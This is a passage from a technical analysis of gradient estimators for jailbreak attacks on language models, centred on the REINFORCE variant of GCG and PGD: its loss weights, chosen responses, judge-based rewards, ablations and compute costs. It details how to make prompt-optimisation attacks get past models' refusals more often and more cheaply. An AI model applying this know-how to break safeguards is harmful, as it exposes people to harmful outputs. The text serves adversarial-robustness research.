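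The earlier example with a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer doesn't meet this condition. The full answer has a score of 2.5 and the other two have scores of ±0.5, so its squared score is 25 times as large as theirs.

| Baseline | Value | Variance of a one-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.548 |
| Expected reward | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| Variance-minimising | 0.76 | 0.050 |

The expected reward removes 41% of the variance and the best constant removes 91%.

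That example is flattering because its rewards aren't rare. For a reward of 0 or 1, let $v_0$ be the average squared score of the unrewarded responses. The formula becomes

$$b^* = \frac{p\,v}{p\,v + (1-p)\,v_0}$$

and substituting it back shows that the best baseline reduces the mean squared size of the estimate by exactly the fraction $b^*$. If rewarded and unrewarded responses have scores of similar size, $b^*$ is just $p$. The reduction is then 99.9% at $p = 0.999$, half at $p = 0.5$ and 0.1% at $p = 0.001$. Even if the rewarded responses had ten times the squared score, the reduction at $p = 0.001$ would be only about 1%. When rewards are rare, zero is already close to the ideal baseline.

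### The leave-one-out baseline

An attacker doesn't know the expected reward and has to estimate it. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, use the other samples for this. Each response's baseline is the mean reward of the other $K - 1$ responses:

$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\Big] S_i$$

The responses are independent draws, so the estimate remains unbiased. Kool and colleagues tested the idea on a model that learns to plan short routes through 20 cities, and the model needed less data to reach the same performance. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimator, known as RLOO, to training language models from human feedback. Geisler and colleagues apply it to the prompt gradient.

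Take four responses with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0). The first has a baseline of 0 and a weight of 1. Each of the others has a baseline of 1/3, because one of the other three responses was rewarded, and a weight of −1/3. The gradient is

$$\hat{G} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[S_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(S_2 + S_3 + S_4)\big]$$

The estimate increases the probability of the rewarded response and reduces that of the three refusals. Without a baseline, the estimate would be $\tfrac14 S_1$, and the refusals would contribute nothing to it.

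Including the refusals doesn't obviously help, because a baseline estimated from three rewards is itself noisy. If all scores are of similar size and the true gradient is small compared with the noise, the variance with RLOO is about $(1-p)\,K/(K-1)$ times the variance without a baseline. RLOO therefore reduces the variance only when $p$ is greater than $1/K$. With four responses and rare rewards, the variance is about a third higher than without a baseline, because the average of three refusal scores adds noise. At $p = 0.5$, RLOO removes a third of the variance. In the three-response example it removes 30%, because the full answer has a large score.

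These figures are consistent with the good results Ahmadian and colleagues report. Their rewards came from a model trained only to predict which of two responses people prefer, so the zero point of its scores is arbitrary, and subtracting a baseline may remove a large constant. There is no such constant when a judge gives scores between 0 and 1 that are nearly always close to 0.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training reasoning models, subtracts the mean of all $K$ rewards, including the response's own. This breaks the independence condition, but it changes the mean of the estimate only by a factor of $(K-1)/K$. In the example, the weights become 3/4 and −1/4. This doesn't matter for GCG, because rescaling the gradient leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, and for PGD a larger step size makes up for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to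 training with reinforcement learning, tells readers to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

### When all the rewards are equal

If all four responses earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean of the others and every weight is zero. When each response earns a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, this happens with probability $p^4 + (1-p)^4$, which is 12.5% at $p = 0.5$, 66% at $p = 0.1$ and 99.6% at $p = 0.001$. This matters little when all four responses succeed, because there is not much left to improve, but when all four fail, the estimate gives the attack no information about how to change the prompt. Any weighted average of four zeros is zero, so a better baseline built from the same rewards can't help.

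Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the baseline for these cases. If all the responses are harmless, the attack then moves away from them. To see how much such a step is worth, consider a constant baseline of 1, which gives rewarded responses no weight and unrewarded ones a weight of −1. The estimate is still unbiased, but its relative variance is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,v_0}{p^2\,\|m\|^2} - 1$$

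If the scores are of similar size, the number of responses needed grows as $1/p^2$. At $p = 0.001$, the attack would need on the order of a million responses, compared with a thousand for the plain estimator. This is because making one refusal less likely mostly makes other refusals more likely. The step is much more useful if the model nearly always refuses in the same words, because $v_0$ is then small.

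*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared constant baselines of 0 and 1 with the group mean in training and found similar accuracy for all three. Theory predicts this for large batches, where the noise averages out, but not for an attack step with four responses.

A judge's scores are seldom exactly equal. Scores of (0.002, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) give RLOO weights in the same proportions as (1, 0, 0, 0), but a thousand times smaller, so GCG would shortlist the same tokens. This helps if the small differences reflect how firm each refusal is; otherwise the attack follows noise in the scores.

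When too many groups in training contain responses that all get the same reward, *What Broke & Why* recommends dynamic sampling, which discards those groups and draws others, so training continues on problems the model solves some of the time. An attack on a single request can't switch to another problem. It could keep sampling until a reward appears, but at $p = 0.001$ that takes 1,000 responses on average.

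### Other remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to average more responses. Halving the typical error takes four times as many, and the attacker has to generate each one, have it judged and compute its gradient. If the model refuses in a few stock phrases, duplicates may also waste some of the samples. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) presents a method that avoids duplicates and keeps the estimate unbiased. Because its samples are not independent, the method needs a special sampling procedure and corrective weights.

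A learned value function replaces the mean of the other rewards with a prediction, which requires training a second model alongside the first. PPO, the standard method that uses one, typically keeps up to four models in memory, according to Ahmadian and colleagues. *BASIS* (2026) says that a value model and repeated sampling both give accurate baselines but need more compute, while a single average for the whole batch needs little compute but may fit individual prompts badly. An attack works on one prompt at a time, so predicting the reward from the prompt means predicting a single number. A running average of the rewards from earlier steps estimates that number with almost no extra compute. It adds no bias because it doesn't depend on the current responses, but it lags behind as the prompt changes. If no response has ever earned a reward, the average is also zero.

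Predicting the reward from a partial response is more useful, because it allows credit for individual tokens. If the predicted reward jumps when the model writes a certain token, that token gets most of the credit and the rest get little. In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) found that a learned value function greatly sped up convergence. However, they worked with synthetic problems and molecules, and did not compare variances. They also tried crediting each step only with the rewards that come after it, which can't help when a judge gives the only reward at the end.

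Methods that rely more on predictions to reduce variance introduce bias when the predictions are wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues varied this trade-off while training a 7B Llama model, and the reward fell steadily as they accepted more bias for less variance. They attribute this to pre-trained models concentrating their probability on a few likely tokens, which makes variance less of a problem than in other reinforcement learning. I don't expect this argument to apply to attacks, where the probability is concentrated on refusals and rewarded responses are therefore rare.

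Per-token credit is also possible without a value function. In *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026) hold a partly finished response fixed, complete it in several ways and compare the rewards. Under independence assumptions, the variance falls in proportion to the number of completions. Completions take little compute in their setting because a masked diffusion model can fill in all the missing tokens at once, whereas an ordinary language model has to generate each continuation token by token.

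### Importance sampling

None of these methods makes rewarded responses much more common. Importance sampling does, by drawing responses from a different distribution $q$ and correcting for the difference with a weight:

$$\nabla_X J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{P(y \mid X)}{q(y)}\,R(y)\,\nabla_X \log P(y \mid X)\right]$$

The weighted estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ can produce every rewarded response. Suppose the target model gives a rewarded response with probability 0.001 and $q$ gives one with probability 0.5, with the rewarded responses in the same proportions as under the target model. Each rewarded response then has a weight of 0.002, and the best-case relative variance falls from 999 to 1.

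Such a $q$ is hard to find. Re and colleagues prove that the best choice for estimating the average of a quantity $f$ is proportional to $P(y)\,|f(y)|$. When $f$ is a 0-or-1 reward, this is the target model's own distribution restricted to rewarded responses. Sampling from it directly would require a way to get those responses out of the model, which is what the attack is meant to find.

A poor substitute can make the estimate worse, because the weight is a product over tokens. If the target model gives every token of a 128-token response 10% more probability than $q$ does, the weight is $1.1^{128}$, or about 200,000. A few responses with huge weights can then dominate the average. Kool and colleagues note that normalising the weights lowers the variance but biases the estimate. Geisler and colleagues leave the weights out for the responses they choose, which avoids extreme weights but also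 biases their estimate.

### Measured reductions in variance

In October 2026, Re and colleagues measured the variance of gradients to test a method based on potentials. A potential assigns a number to every partial response, and the quantity of interest is the sum of the changes in that number from one token to the next. Each change depends on which token the model sampled, so the method replaces it with its average over all possible next tokens, using probabilities the model has already computed. This leaves the mean the same and usually lowers the variance. A perfect potential, equal to the expected final value given the partial response, would leave no variance.

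They took 20 checkpoints from training a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and computed the gradients of seven losses, using 20 responses to each of 512 prompts. In all 135 comparisons, the variance was lower than under ordinary sampling, with ratios between 0.11 and 0.98. A ratio of 0.11 is equivalent to taking about nine times as many samples, and a ratio of 0.98 to taking about 2% more. The gains shrank as training went on. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, the ratio rose from 0.35 at step 50 to 0.92 at step 938. These results all come from a single training run.

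No judge was involved, and the seven losses are sums of per-token terms, which makes a good potential easy to write down. A judge's verdict can't be split into such terms. Two of the other experiments are closer to that case, although they estimated probabilities rather than gradients. For the probability that a detector finds a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) in a text, the median reduction in variance was 36%. For the probability that a text has a given readability score, potentials learned from samples reduced the variance by 12%. An attack would also have to learn its potential, so 12% is probably the better guide.

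Li and colleagues report a more striking result, though it comes from training rather than attacks. They give each token its own baseline, weighted by the squared scores accumulated up to that point. With this baseline, training on maths problems with four responses per problem matched training with 32 and used about two thirds fewer tokens. Geisler and colleagues use up to four responses in their attack, but the two settings aren't directly comparable. A group without any reward wastes a whole attack step but only part of a training update, which averages over many problems.

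These gradient measurements and results come from training model weights, not from optimising prompts. The $1/p$ law and the proof that baselines leave the estimate unbiased apply to both, because neither depends on which parameters the gradient is for. The size of the variance reductions depends on the parameters, the model and the reward.

The evidence from prompt optimisation is less direct. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), which learns a distribution over prompts from rewards, reports that the plain estimator had trouble converging because of its high variance, and uses a variance-reduced version instead. *p1* (2026) measured the variance of rewards, not gradients, while optimising system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, rewards varied more between responses to the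 same system prompt than between system prompts, so a single reward was weak evidence of which prompt was better. Optimisation worked best on the problems where the choice of system prompt mattered more.

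## The 2025 REINFORCE attack and its four chosen responses

When a model refuses almost every time, a gradient estimated from a few sampled responses is usually zero. Geisler and colleagues avoid this by choosing most of the responses instead of sampling them. Each step of their attack uses at most four responses: a fixed seed response, the greedy response, one random sample and the best harmful response found so far. This estimate is biased but rarely zero. On Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded about twice as often as the single-target version.

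### The loss and its weights

Call the responses $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)}$ and their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$. The attack minimises

$$\ell(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\mathrm{CE}(y^{(i)} \mid X), \qquad w_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big(0.1 + \sum_{j \ne i} R_j\Big)$$

Lowering this loss makes responses with positive weights more likely and responses with negative weights less likely. The attack treats the weights as constants when it differentiates the loss. The gradient is therefore the negative of the leave-one-out estimate, apart from a constant factor and a slightly different baseline.

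The single-target loss is the special case with one response. If that response is the affirmative one and its reward is 1, its weight is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the loss is 0.9 times the cross-entropy that ordinary GCG minimises. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change which token swap has the lowest loss, so GCG would pick the same swaps with either loss.

The ordinary leave-one-out baseline is the mean of the other $K-1$ rewards. The baseline here is the mean of $K$ numbers, namely those rewards and the constant 0.1, as if every set contained an extra response with a reward of 0.1. For four responses the weights are:

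| Rewards | Ordinary leave-one-out weights | Weights in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 and three times −0.333 | 0.975 and three times −0.275 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | twice 0.667 and twice −0.667 | twice 0.725 and twice −0.525 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 each | −0.025 each |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 each | 0.225 each |

The attack's weights add up to the mean reward minus 0.1, while the ordinary weights always add up to zero. The attack therefore makes all four responses more likely when all are harmful, and slightly less likely when none is. The 0.1 matters mainly when none is harmful. When all four are harmful, each weight would still be 0.25 without it, because the attack divides by $K$ where the ordinary formula divides by $K-1$.

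The constant also stops the attack from acting on meaningless differences between scores. The ordinary baseline would treat rewards of (0.002, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) like (1, 0, 0, 0). With the constant, the weights are −0.024, −0.025, −0.025 and −0.025, so all four responses count as almost equally bad. Such small differences can be noise. Geisler and colleagues found that the judge's score shifts slightly with the amount of padding, the filler tokens that bring all the texts in a batch to the same length, so they pad every response to 128 tokens.

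The reward is $p/(p+n)$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "yes" and $n$ is the probability of the most likely other token. If the judge assigns 0.6 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no", the reward is 0.67. The reward exceeds 0.5 exactly when "yes" is the judge's most likely verdict, which is also HarmBench's test for success. The GCG version of the attack uses the same Llama 2 13B judge for its rewards as for the final ASR, so it can raise its ASR by exploiting that judge's mistakes. The PGD version uses the smaller Mistral 7B judge to save memory.

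### What changes inside GCG and PGD

One step of REINFORCE-GCG goes as follows.

1. The target model writes a greedy response and a random response to the current prompt, each up to 128 tokens long. It also continues the seed to that length.
2. The judge scores each response at several lengths: about 20, 40, 80 and 128 tokens.
3. The attack differentiates the weighted loss and uses the gradient to build 512 candidate prompts, in the same way as ordinary GCG.
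4. The target model computes how likely the responses are under each candidate. The weights stay as they were, and the attack leaves out the random sample. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the next prompt.

The last of these steps computes the loss exactly, but for responses to the previous prompt. Using each candidate's own responses would require generating and judging a new set for all 512 candidates. Instead, the attack picks the candidate that does most to make known harmful responses likely and known refusals unlikely. The model generates responses to that candidate only at the start of the next iteration.

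Geisler and colleagues added a few rules to make this more reliable. While the greedy response is harmless, the selection compares only the first 40 tokens, increasing to 80 and then 128 as harmful text appears further into the response. Once the greedy response is harmful, the attack accepts a new prompt only if the greedy response stays harmful. It returns the best prompt of the whole run, which may not be the last one.

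PGD has no candidates to choose from. The weighted loss replaces the cross-entropy, and the gradient step and projections stay the same. However, PGD generates the responses from the discretised prompt but differentiates their log-probabilities at the relaxed prompt, so even a properly random sample would give a biased estimate. GCG doesn't have this problem, because its current prompt always consists of real tokens.

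If PGD goes 100 iterations without improvement, it restarts from its best discrete prompt so far or, half the time, from a promising prompt found for another request in the same batch.

### What each response contributes

The seed is usually the affirmative response. Its opening is fixed in advance, so it adds no sampling noise, and the attack raises its reward to 0.5 if the judge scores it lower. Without this minimum, its reward would often be zero, because the HarmBench judge tends to score very short texts as zero. Before the attack has found any harmful response, the set typically consists of the seed and two refusals. Rewards of (0.5, 0, 0) give weights of 0.467, −0.2 and −0.2. The attack then favors prompts that make the affirmative response more likely, as a single-target attack would, and that also make the two refusals less likely.

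A seed biases the search toward the opening the researcher chose. The continuation limits this bias because the minimum reward applies only to the original opening. If the model agrees and then refuses, the refusal earns its true reward of about zero. A single-target attack cannot account for that later refusal.

The choice of seed still affects how often the REINFORCE attack succeeds. Zhu and colleagues' AdvPrefix includes a method for generating openings that suit a particular model. When Geisler and colleagues used these openings as seeds on Llama 3 8B, REINFORCE's ASR rose from 0.73 to 0.81. Single-target GCG is much more sensitive to wording, and using the same openings as its target raised its ASR from 0.35 to 0.70, nearly matching REINFORCE with the standard seed.

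The greedy response also has no sampling noise for a given prompt. It approximates the model's most probable response and takes little compute to generate. HarmBench judges the greedy response, so including it brings the loss closer to the final metric. However, the loss gives it far more weight than its probability would justify. If the model gives each token of a 128-token response 95% probability, the whole response has a probability of only about 0.0014 ($0.95^{128}$). Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful greedy response doesn't mean other responses are harmful, and that the greedy response may change with small changes to the prompt.

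REINFORCE requires responses sampled from the model's own distribution, and only the random sample comes close. The attack samples it at a temperature of 0.7 from the 256 most likely tokens at each position. A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens, so probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05, and unusual responses become rarer. The random sample is the main source of variance in the estimate. Geisler and colleagues found that taking more random samples made little difference once they accounted for the extra compute.

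The best harmful response lets the attack reuse an earlier success. A response qualifies once its reward exceeds 0.2. Up to a reward of 0.75, the attack keeps the most harmful response it has seen. Above that, it prefers responses that are longer or more likely under the model. Suppose one response in a thousand is harmful and the random sample is one of them. If the attack used only fresh samples, this response would affect a single step, and the next harmful one would take another thousand steps on average to appear. By storing the response, the attack can use it in every later step until a better one replaces it. This increases the bias, since the response was sampled under an earlier prompt and may be very unlikely under the current one.

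### Why the bias helps

In the exact gradient, each response counts in proportion to its probability. A response $y$ contributes

$$P(y \mid X)\,R(y)\,\nabla_X \log P(y \mid X)$$

Suppose the seed has a reward of 1 and a probability of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. A 26-token opening has this probability if the model gives its tokens an average probability of 46%, so this is not an extreme case. The exact gradient multiplies the seed's score by $e^{-20}$. With rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0), the attack multiplies the same score by 0.975, a factor nearly 500 million times as large.

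A sampled estimate would practically never include the seed, and even in an exact gradient, any likelier response with a small reward could outweigh it. For example, a response with a probability of $e^{-10}$ and a reward of 0.01 has a factor about 220 times as large as the seed's. The seed's small factor wouldn't matter if the seed were the only response contributing to the gradient, because rescaling the whole gradient doesn't change GCG's ranking of tokens.

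The exact gradient is correct about small changes, but an attack makes hundreds of changes in a row. Raising the seed's log-probability from −20 to −15 adds only about 0.0000003 to the expected reward, while raising it from −5 to 0 adds 0.99. If an attack followed the expected reward, there would be almost no difference between swaps until the seed was fairly likely. Both increases are five units of log-probability, so an attack that follows log-probability can measure its progress from the start.

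Correcting the bias would remove this advantage. An unbiased estimator could weight the chosen responses by their exact probabilities, which the model computes anyway, and estimate the contribution of all the others by sampling from the model's own distribution. But the seed's term would again be multiplied by $e^{-20}$. Geisler and colleagues say that importance sampling could probably remove most of the bias, but they kept the simple estimator because it was effective.

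The attack's objective therefore differs considerably from its estimator. The expected reward covers all the model's possible responses, but each gradient comes from at most four, three of which the attack chooses for their usefulness. When Geisler and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that the method looks at the model's "entire range of possible answers", this describes the objective but not the estimator. At each step, the attack optimizes a weighted sum of log-probabilities, which resembles the expected reward when the weights are good.

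### Why a lower loss need not mean a better prompt

Geisler and colleagues concede that their loss, like the affirmative objective they criticise, is not strictly consistent. Their loss falls short of strict consistency because of its changing baselines, chosen responses and single random sample.

A small example shows the effect of the baselines. It uses only the seed and the greedy response, with cross-entropies averaged per token. Early in the attack the greedy response is a refusal. The rewards are 0.5 for the seed and 0 for the refusal, which gives weights of 0.45 and −0.30. With cross-entropies of 0.8 for the seed and 0.1 for the refusal, the loss is 0.45 × 0.8 − 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.33. Later the greedy response becomes harmful and both rewards are 1, so both weights are 0.45. If the cross-entropies are now 0.8 and 0.3, the loss rises to about 0.50 even though the attack has succeeded.

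This matters when the attack compares prompts from different steps to decide which one to return, but not within a step, where all 512 candidates share the same responses and weights. For the comparison across steps, Geisler and colleagues leave out the random sample, add 10 to the loss when the greedy response is harmless, and double the greedy response's weight when it is harmful. In the example, the two values become 10.33 and 0.63, which puts the prompts in the right order.

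These adjustments are sensible but ad hoc. Geisler and colleagues report that the loss still correlated well with progress. They suggest that a baseline of zero might make it more consistent, but give no results for that variant.

### Credit for individual tokens

A response may turn harmful or harmless partway through, so a single reward for all its tokens is imprecise. The attack refines this reward in three ways.

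Scoring responses at several lengths lets the attack give different rewards to tokens at different positions. Geisler and colleagues introduced the intermediate scores because the judge's nearly binary scores for whole responses give the search little guidance. The intermediate scores also show when a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The shortest texts often score zero even when the rest of the response is harmful, so the attack uses the highest score across the lengths as the reward for the opening.

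The attack also shares rewards between responses that begin identically. Suppose two of the four responses open with the same ten tokens, after which one complies and the other refuses. With rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0), the shared opening would get a combined weight of 0.975 − 0.275 = 0.70, because the refusal's negative weight partly cancels the compliant response's positive weight. The attack instead gives both openings the higher reward, so the rewards for those ten tokens are (1, 1, 0, 0) and the combined weight is 2 × 0.725 = 1.45. After the responses diverge, the refusal has a negative weight again. Geisler and colleagues compare this to tree search, in which the value of a branch point depends on the branches that follow it.

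Finally, the first token counts five times as much as the 128th, with a linear decline in between. Early tokens determine much of what follows, and emphasising them keeps a long response from dominating the estimate with terms that have little to do with the verdict. Geisler and colleagues say the effect on performance was not pivotal, but they don't report separate success rates for this weighting or the shared rewards.

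### Which responses matter

Geisler and colleagues started from ordinary GCG on Llama 3 8B and added the responses one at a time to find out which ones caused the improvement. The results below give the ASR when the judge scores 128 or 512 tokens of the greedy response.

| Responses in the loss | ASR, 128 tokens | ASR, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only (ordinary GCG) | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Seed and random sample | 0.22 | 0.36 |
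| The same, with the seed continued to 128 tokens | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| The same, plus the best harmful response | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| The same, plus the greedy response | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Geisler and colleagues were surprised that the random sample didn't help. On a model that usually refuses, the sample is nearly always another refusal, which gives the attack little useful information. When the sample is harmful, the attack doesn't keep it for the next step.

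The best harmful response accounts for the first large gain, from 0.34 to 0.56. It depends on the random sample, because a harmful response has to appear before the attack can store it. Sampling therefore seems more useful for finding responses than for estimating the gradient. The greedy response brings the second gain, to 0.73. Part of this gain may reflect the metric, since HarmBench scores only the greedy response.

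The numbers are less precise than their two decimals suggest. Geisler and colleagues say they used 50 requests for their ablations instead of the full 200. The three middle rows fit this, because all six values are multiples of 0.02. The first and last rows match the main results for all 200 requests, and 50 requests can't produce 0.35 or 0.73. The difference between 0.36 and 0.34 is a single request. The step from 0.34 to 0.56 probably compares two results on 50 requests, an increase of 11 successes. The step from 0.56 to 0.73 probably compares 50 requests with 200, so its size is uncertain.

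The order in which the responses were added also matters, because no run combined the seed and the greedy response without the memory. The greedy response might have produced much of the gain by itself. No run used random samples alone, which would be the closest setup to the unbiased estimator. The experiments therefore don't test the theory's prediction that this setup would do badly on a model that nearly always refuses.

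Geisler and colleagues plotted the first 50 steps of one randomly chosen attack on Llama 3 8B. The plot shows how the responses work together. In step 7 the random sample was harmful, and the attack stored it. In step 17 the greedy response became harmful too. After that, the random samples were harmful more often, so the attack had changed the distribution of responses and not just the greedy response.

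The seed's cross-entropy fell during the first steps, then rose once the greedy response became harmful. The seed had apparently moved the model in a useful direction before the attack shifted toward other responses. A single-target attack would have kept pushing toward the seed. This is one example, but it fits the results with different seeds, in that the seed helps start the search but doesn't determine where it ends.

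### Choosing candidates matters more than proposing them

Geisler and colleagues also tested GCG's two uses of the loss separately on Llama 3 8B. They proposed swaps either at random, with the single-target gradient, or with the REINFORCE gradient, and then chose among the candidates with either the single-target or the REINFORCE loss.

The choice among candidates mattered most. Even random swaps beat ordinary GCG by a large margin when the attack used the REINFORCE loss to choose among them. The single-target gradient worked well with this selection method, which Geisler and colleagues call perhaps their most surprising result. The REINFORCE gradient also seemed to help when the attack used the single-target loss to choose.

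Their explanation is that 512 candidates are more than the attack needs. Even a gradient for the wrong objective gives a varied set, which is likely to contain some swaps that are good for the right one. If this explanation is right, the REINFORCE gradient should matter more with fewer candidates, which Geisler and colleagues didn't test. The selection step is also more accurate than the gradient, which only extrapolates and can therefore predict a swap's effect too poorly to benefit from a better loss. Selection does benefit, because it computes the probabilities of the responses under the actual new prompt.

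Every run that used REINFORCE in either role also used it to select the final prompt. This selection strongly favours prompts whose greedy response the judge has already scored as harmful, and ordinary GCG has no such check. In the runs where the single-target loss chose the candidates, the REINFORCE gradient may therefore have helped less than it seems. This selection could also explain part of the success of random swaps.

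In GCG, most of the benefit comes from the value of the REINFORCE loss and little from its gradient. The version with random swaps needs only the probabilities of given responses, not a gradient. Geisler and colleagues suggest that gradient-free attacks could use the same objective. The result doesn't apply to PGD, where every change to the prompt comes from the gradient.

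## What one step costs in time and compute

Most of the benefit of REINFORCE in GCG comes from using the new loss to choose among 512 candidate prompts, which is usually also the part of a step that takes the most compute. Geisler and colleagues timed an attack on Llama 3 8B, using a 26-token affirmative response and a single 80 GB Nvidia H100 GPU. An ordinary GCG step always took about the same time, but the time for a REINFORCE step depended on what the target model generated.

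| Part of the step | Ordinary GCG | REINFORCE, short harmless responses | REINFORCE, long harmless responses | REINFORCE, long harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | none | 0.5 s | 3.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Gradient | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Judge's rewards | none | 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Selection among 512 candidates | 1.2 s | 1.7 s | 2.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Total | 1.3 s | 2.6 s | about 6.4 s | 13.2 s |

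Two small discrepancies in these figures don't affect the overall comparison. The parts in the fourth column add up to 6.6 seconds, slightly more than the total that Geisler and colleagues give. They also write that the fastest and slowest REINFORCE steps take 2.2 and 11 times as long as an ordinary step, but their totals give 2.0 and 10.2. They seem to have divided by the 1.2 seconds that selection takes in an ordinary step instead of the step's full 1.3 seconds.

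In the slowest case, selection takes about two thirds of the time, generation about a quarter, the judge 5% and the gradient 2%. Selection also takes about two thirds of the fastest step. Generation takes the largest share, about half, when the model writes long refusals, because the attack then compares candidates on only 40 tokens of each response.

Selection is slow because it processes so many tokens. Ordinary GCG computes the probability of 26 response tokens under each of 512 prompts, or about 13,000 tokens in total. REINFORCE-GCG does this for up to three responses of 128 tokens, or about 197,000 in total. Generation produces only 364 tokens, made up of two responses of 128 and a 108-token continuation of the seed, but it produces them one at a time, at about 9 milliseconds each. Selection takes about 0.05 milliseconds per token because the model can process the tokens of a known response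 in parallel.

An attacker could save time by leaving the random sample out of the selection. Geisler and colleagues say this cuts the total by almost 25%, although their timings suggest about 18%. Proposing swaps at random would save only the 0.3 seconds spent computing the gradient. Halving the number of candidates, which may be larger than necessary, should save about 4.5 seconds, a third of the slowest step.

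### The cost of a full run

If every step cost the same, standard runs of 500 steps on one H100 would take this long for one request and for all 200 standard HarmBench requests:

| Type of step | One request | 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 11 minutes | 36 GPU-hours |
| REINFORCE, short harmless responses | 22 minutes | 72 GPU-hours |
| REINFORCE, long harmless responses | 53 minutes | 178 GPU-hours |
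| REINFORCE, long harmful responses | 110 minutes | 367 GPU-hours |

A real run mixes these cases, and it gets slower once the model starts giving harmful responses. Geisler and colleagues didn't stop runs early, so an attack that succeeds in step 17 still goes through hundreds more slow steps in search of a better prompt. Someone who needed only one harmful response could stop much sooner.

Generating a better seed also takes compute. The model-specific AdvPrefix openings for Llama 3 8B took about five minutes per request on two H100s, or ten GPU-minutes, which is nearly as much as a full ordinary GCG run. Generating the openings and then running GCG takes about 21 GPU-minutes in total. On this model, single-target GCG with these openings nearly matched REINFORCE with the standard seed, so improving the target probably achieved most of the gain with less compute than REINFORCE.

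### Why PGD pays a larger multiple

Geisler and colleagues also report averages from an experiment with Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3 8B. A REINFORCE-GCG step used 9.4 times the resources of an ordinary GCG step, and a REINFORCE-PGD step used 33.3 times those of an ordinary PGD step. The GCG average is close to the most demanding case on Llama, which suggests that most steps in these runs involved long, harmful responses.

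The two attacks differ mainly because an ordinary PGD step does so little computation. A GCG step already spends much of its time evaluating candidates, which PGD doesn't have, so generating a few responses lengthens it by a smaller proportion. In the Llama timings, the 3.4 seconds of generation is 2.6 times as long as an ordinary GCG step but 34 times as long as that step's gradient computation, which is closer to what a PGD step involves. The comparison is rough because PGD works on several prompts at once.

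REINFORCE increases the time per step by a larger multiple for PGD than for GCG, but REINFORCE-PGD isn't slower than REINFORCE-GCG because an ordinary PGD step takes much less time. The larger multiple does make PGD's design less suited to REINFORCE. Geisler and colleagues point out that PGD may be wasteful because it generates responses and uses them for only one update, while GCG uses the same responses to compare hundreds of prompts.

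The judge takes up memory as well as time. At two bytes per weight, the target Llama 3 8B needs about 16 GB, the Llama 2 13B judge about 26 GB and the Mistral 7B judge about 14 GB. With GCG, the larger judge fit on an 80 GB GPU. PGD saves time by attacking many prompts in parallel, but each prompt needs its own memory. Even with the smaller judge, Geisler and colleagues had to cut the batch from 30–50 prompts to 17, so the time for each pass through the model was spread over fewer prompts.

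### Success against running time

An attack with slow steps can still be the better choice if it needs fewer of them. To test this, Geisler and colleagues plotted ASR against running time for 50 requests, giving ordinary GCG 5,000 steps instead of the usual 500. On Llama 3 8B, 5,000 GCG steps come to about 108 minutes per request, almost the same as 500 REINFORCE steps at their slowest.

Both REINFORCE attacks outperformed ordinary GCG on Llama 3 8B at most running times, although Geisler and colleagues hadn't tuned them for speed. REINFORCE-PGD did particularly well on Gemma 1.1 2B. The results fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that a lower single-target loss barely raises the success rate.

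The evidence is weaker for PGD than for GCG. The curves score each attack with the judge it used during the search, which for PGD was the Mistral judge. On the full set of requests for Gemma 1.1 2B, that judge rated 96% of REINFORCE-PGD's attacks as successful, while HarmBench's test judge rated 70% as successful at the same response length. The PGD curve for Gemma is therefore probably too high. Geisler and colleagues also compare their attacks only with ordinary GCG here. Ordinary PGD would have been harder to beat, because each of its steps takes a thirty-third of the compute of a REINFORCE-PGD step.

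With 50 requests, an ASR of 0.5 has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small gaps between the curves could be due to chance. The large gain on Llama 3 8B probably isn't, but the exact running time at which one attack overtakes another is uncertain.

### Counting operations

Seconds depend on the hardware. *Sockpuppetting* provides an example: *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports GCG runs on two generations of Nvidia GPU, and the H100 was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast per step as the older A100, depending on the target model. Many researchers therefore count floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $L$ tokens, the usual estimates are

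$$\text{FLOPs}_{\text{forward}} \approx 2NL, \qquad \text{FLOPs}_{\text{backward}} \approx 4NL$$

In the forward pass, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass normally does twice as much work, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the intermediate results. An attack leaves the weights fixed, so it could skip their gradients, which are about half of the backward pass. This saves little in GCG, which computes a gradient for one prompt and then runs forward passes on 512 candidates.

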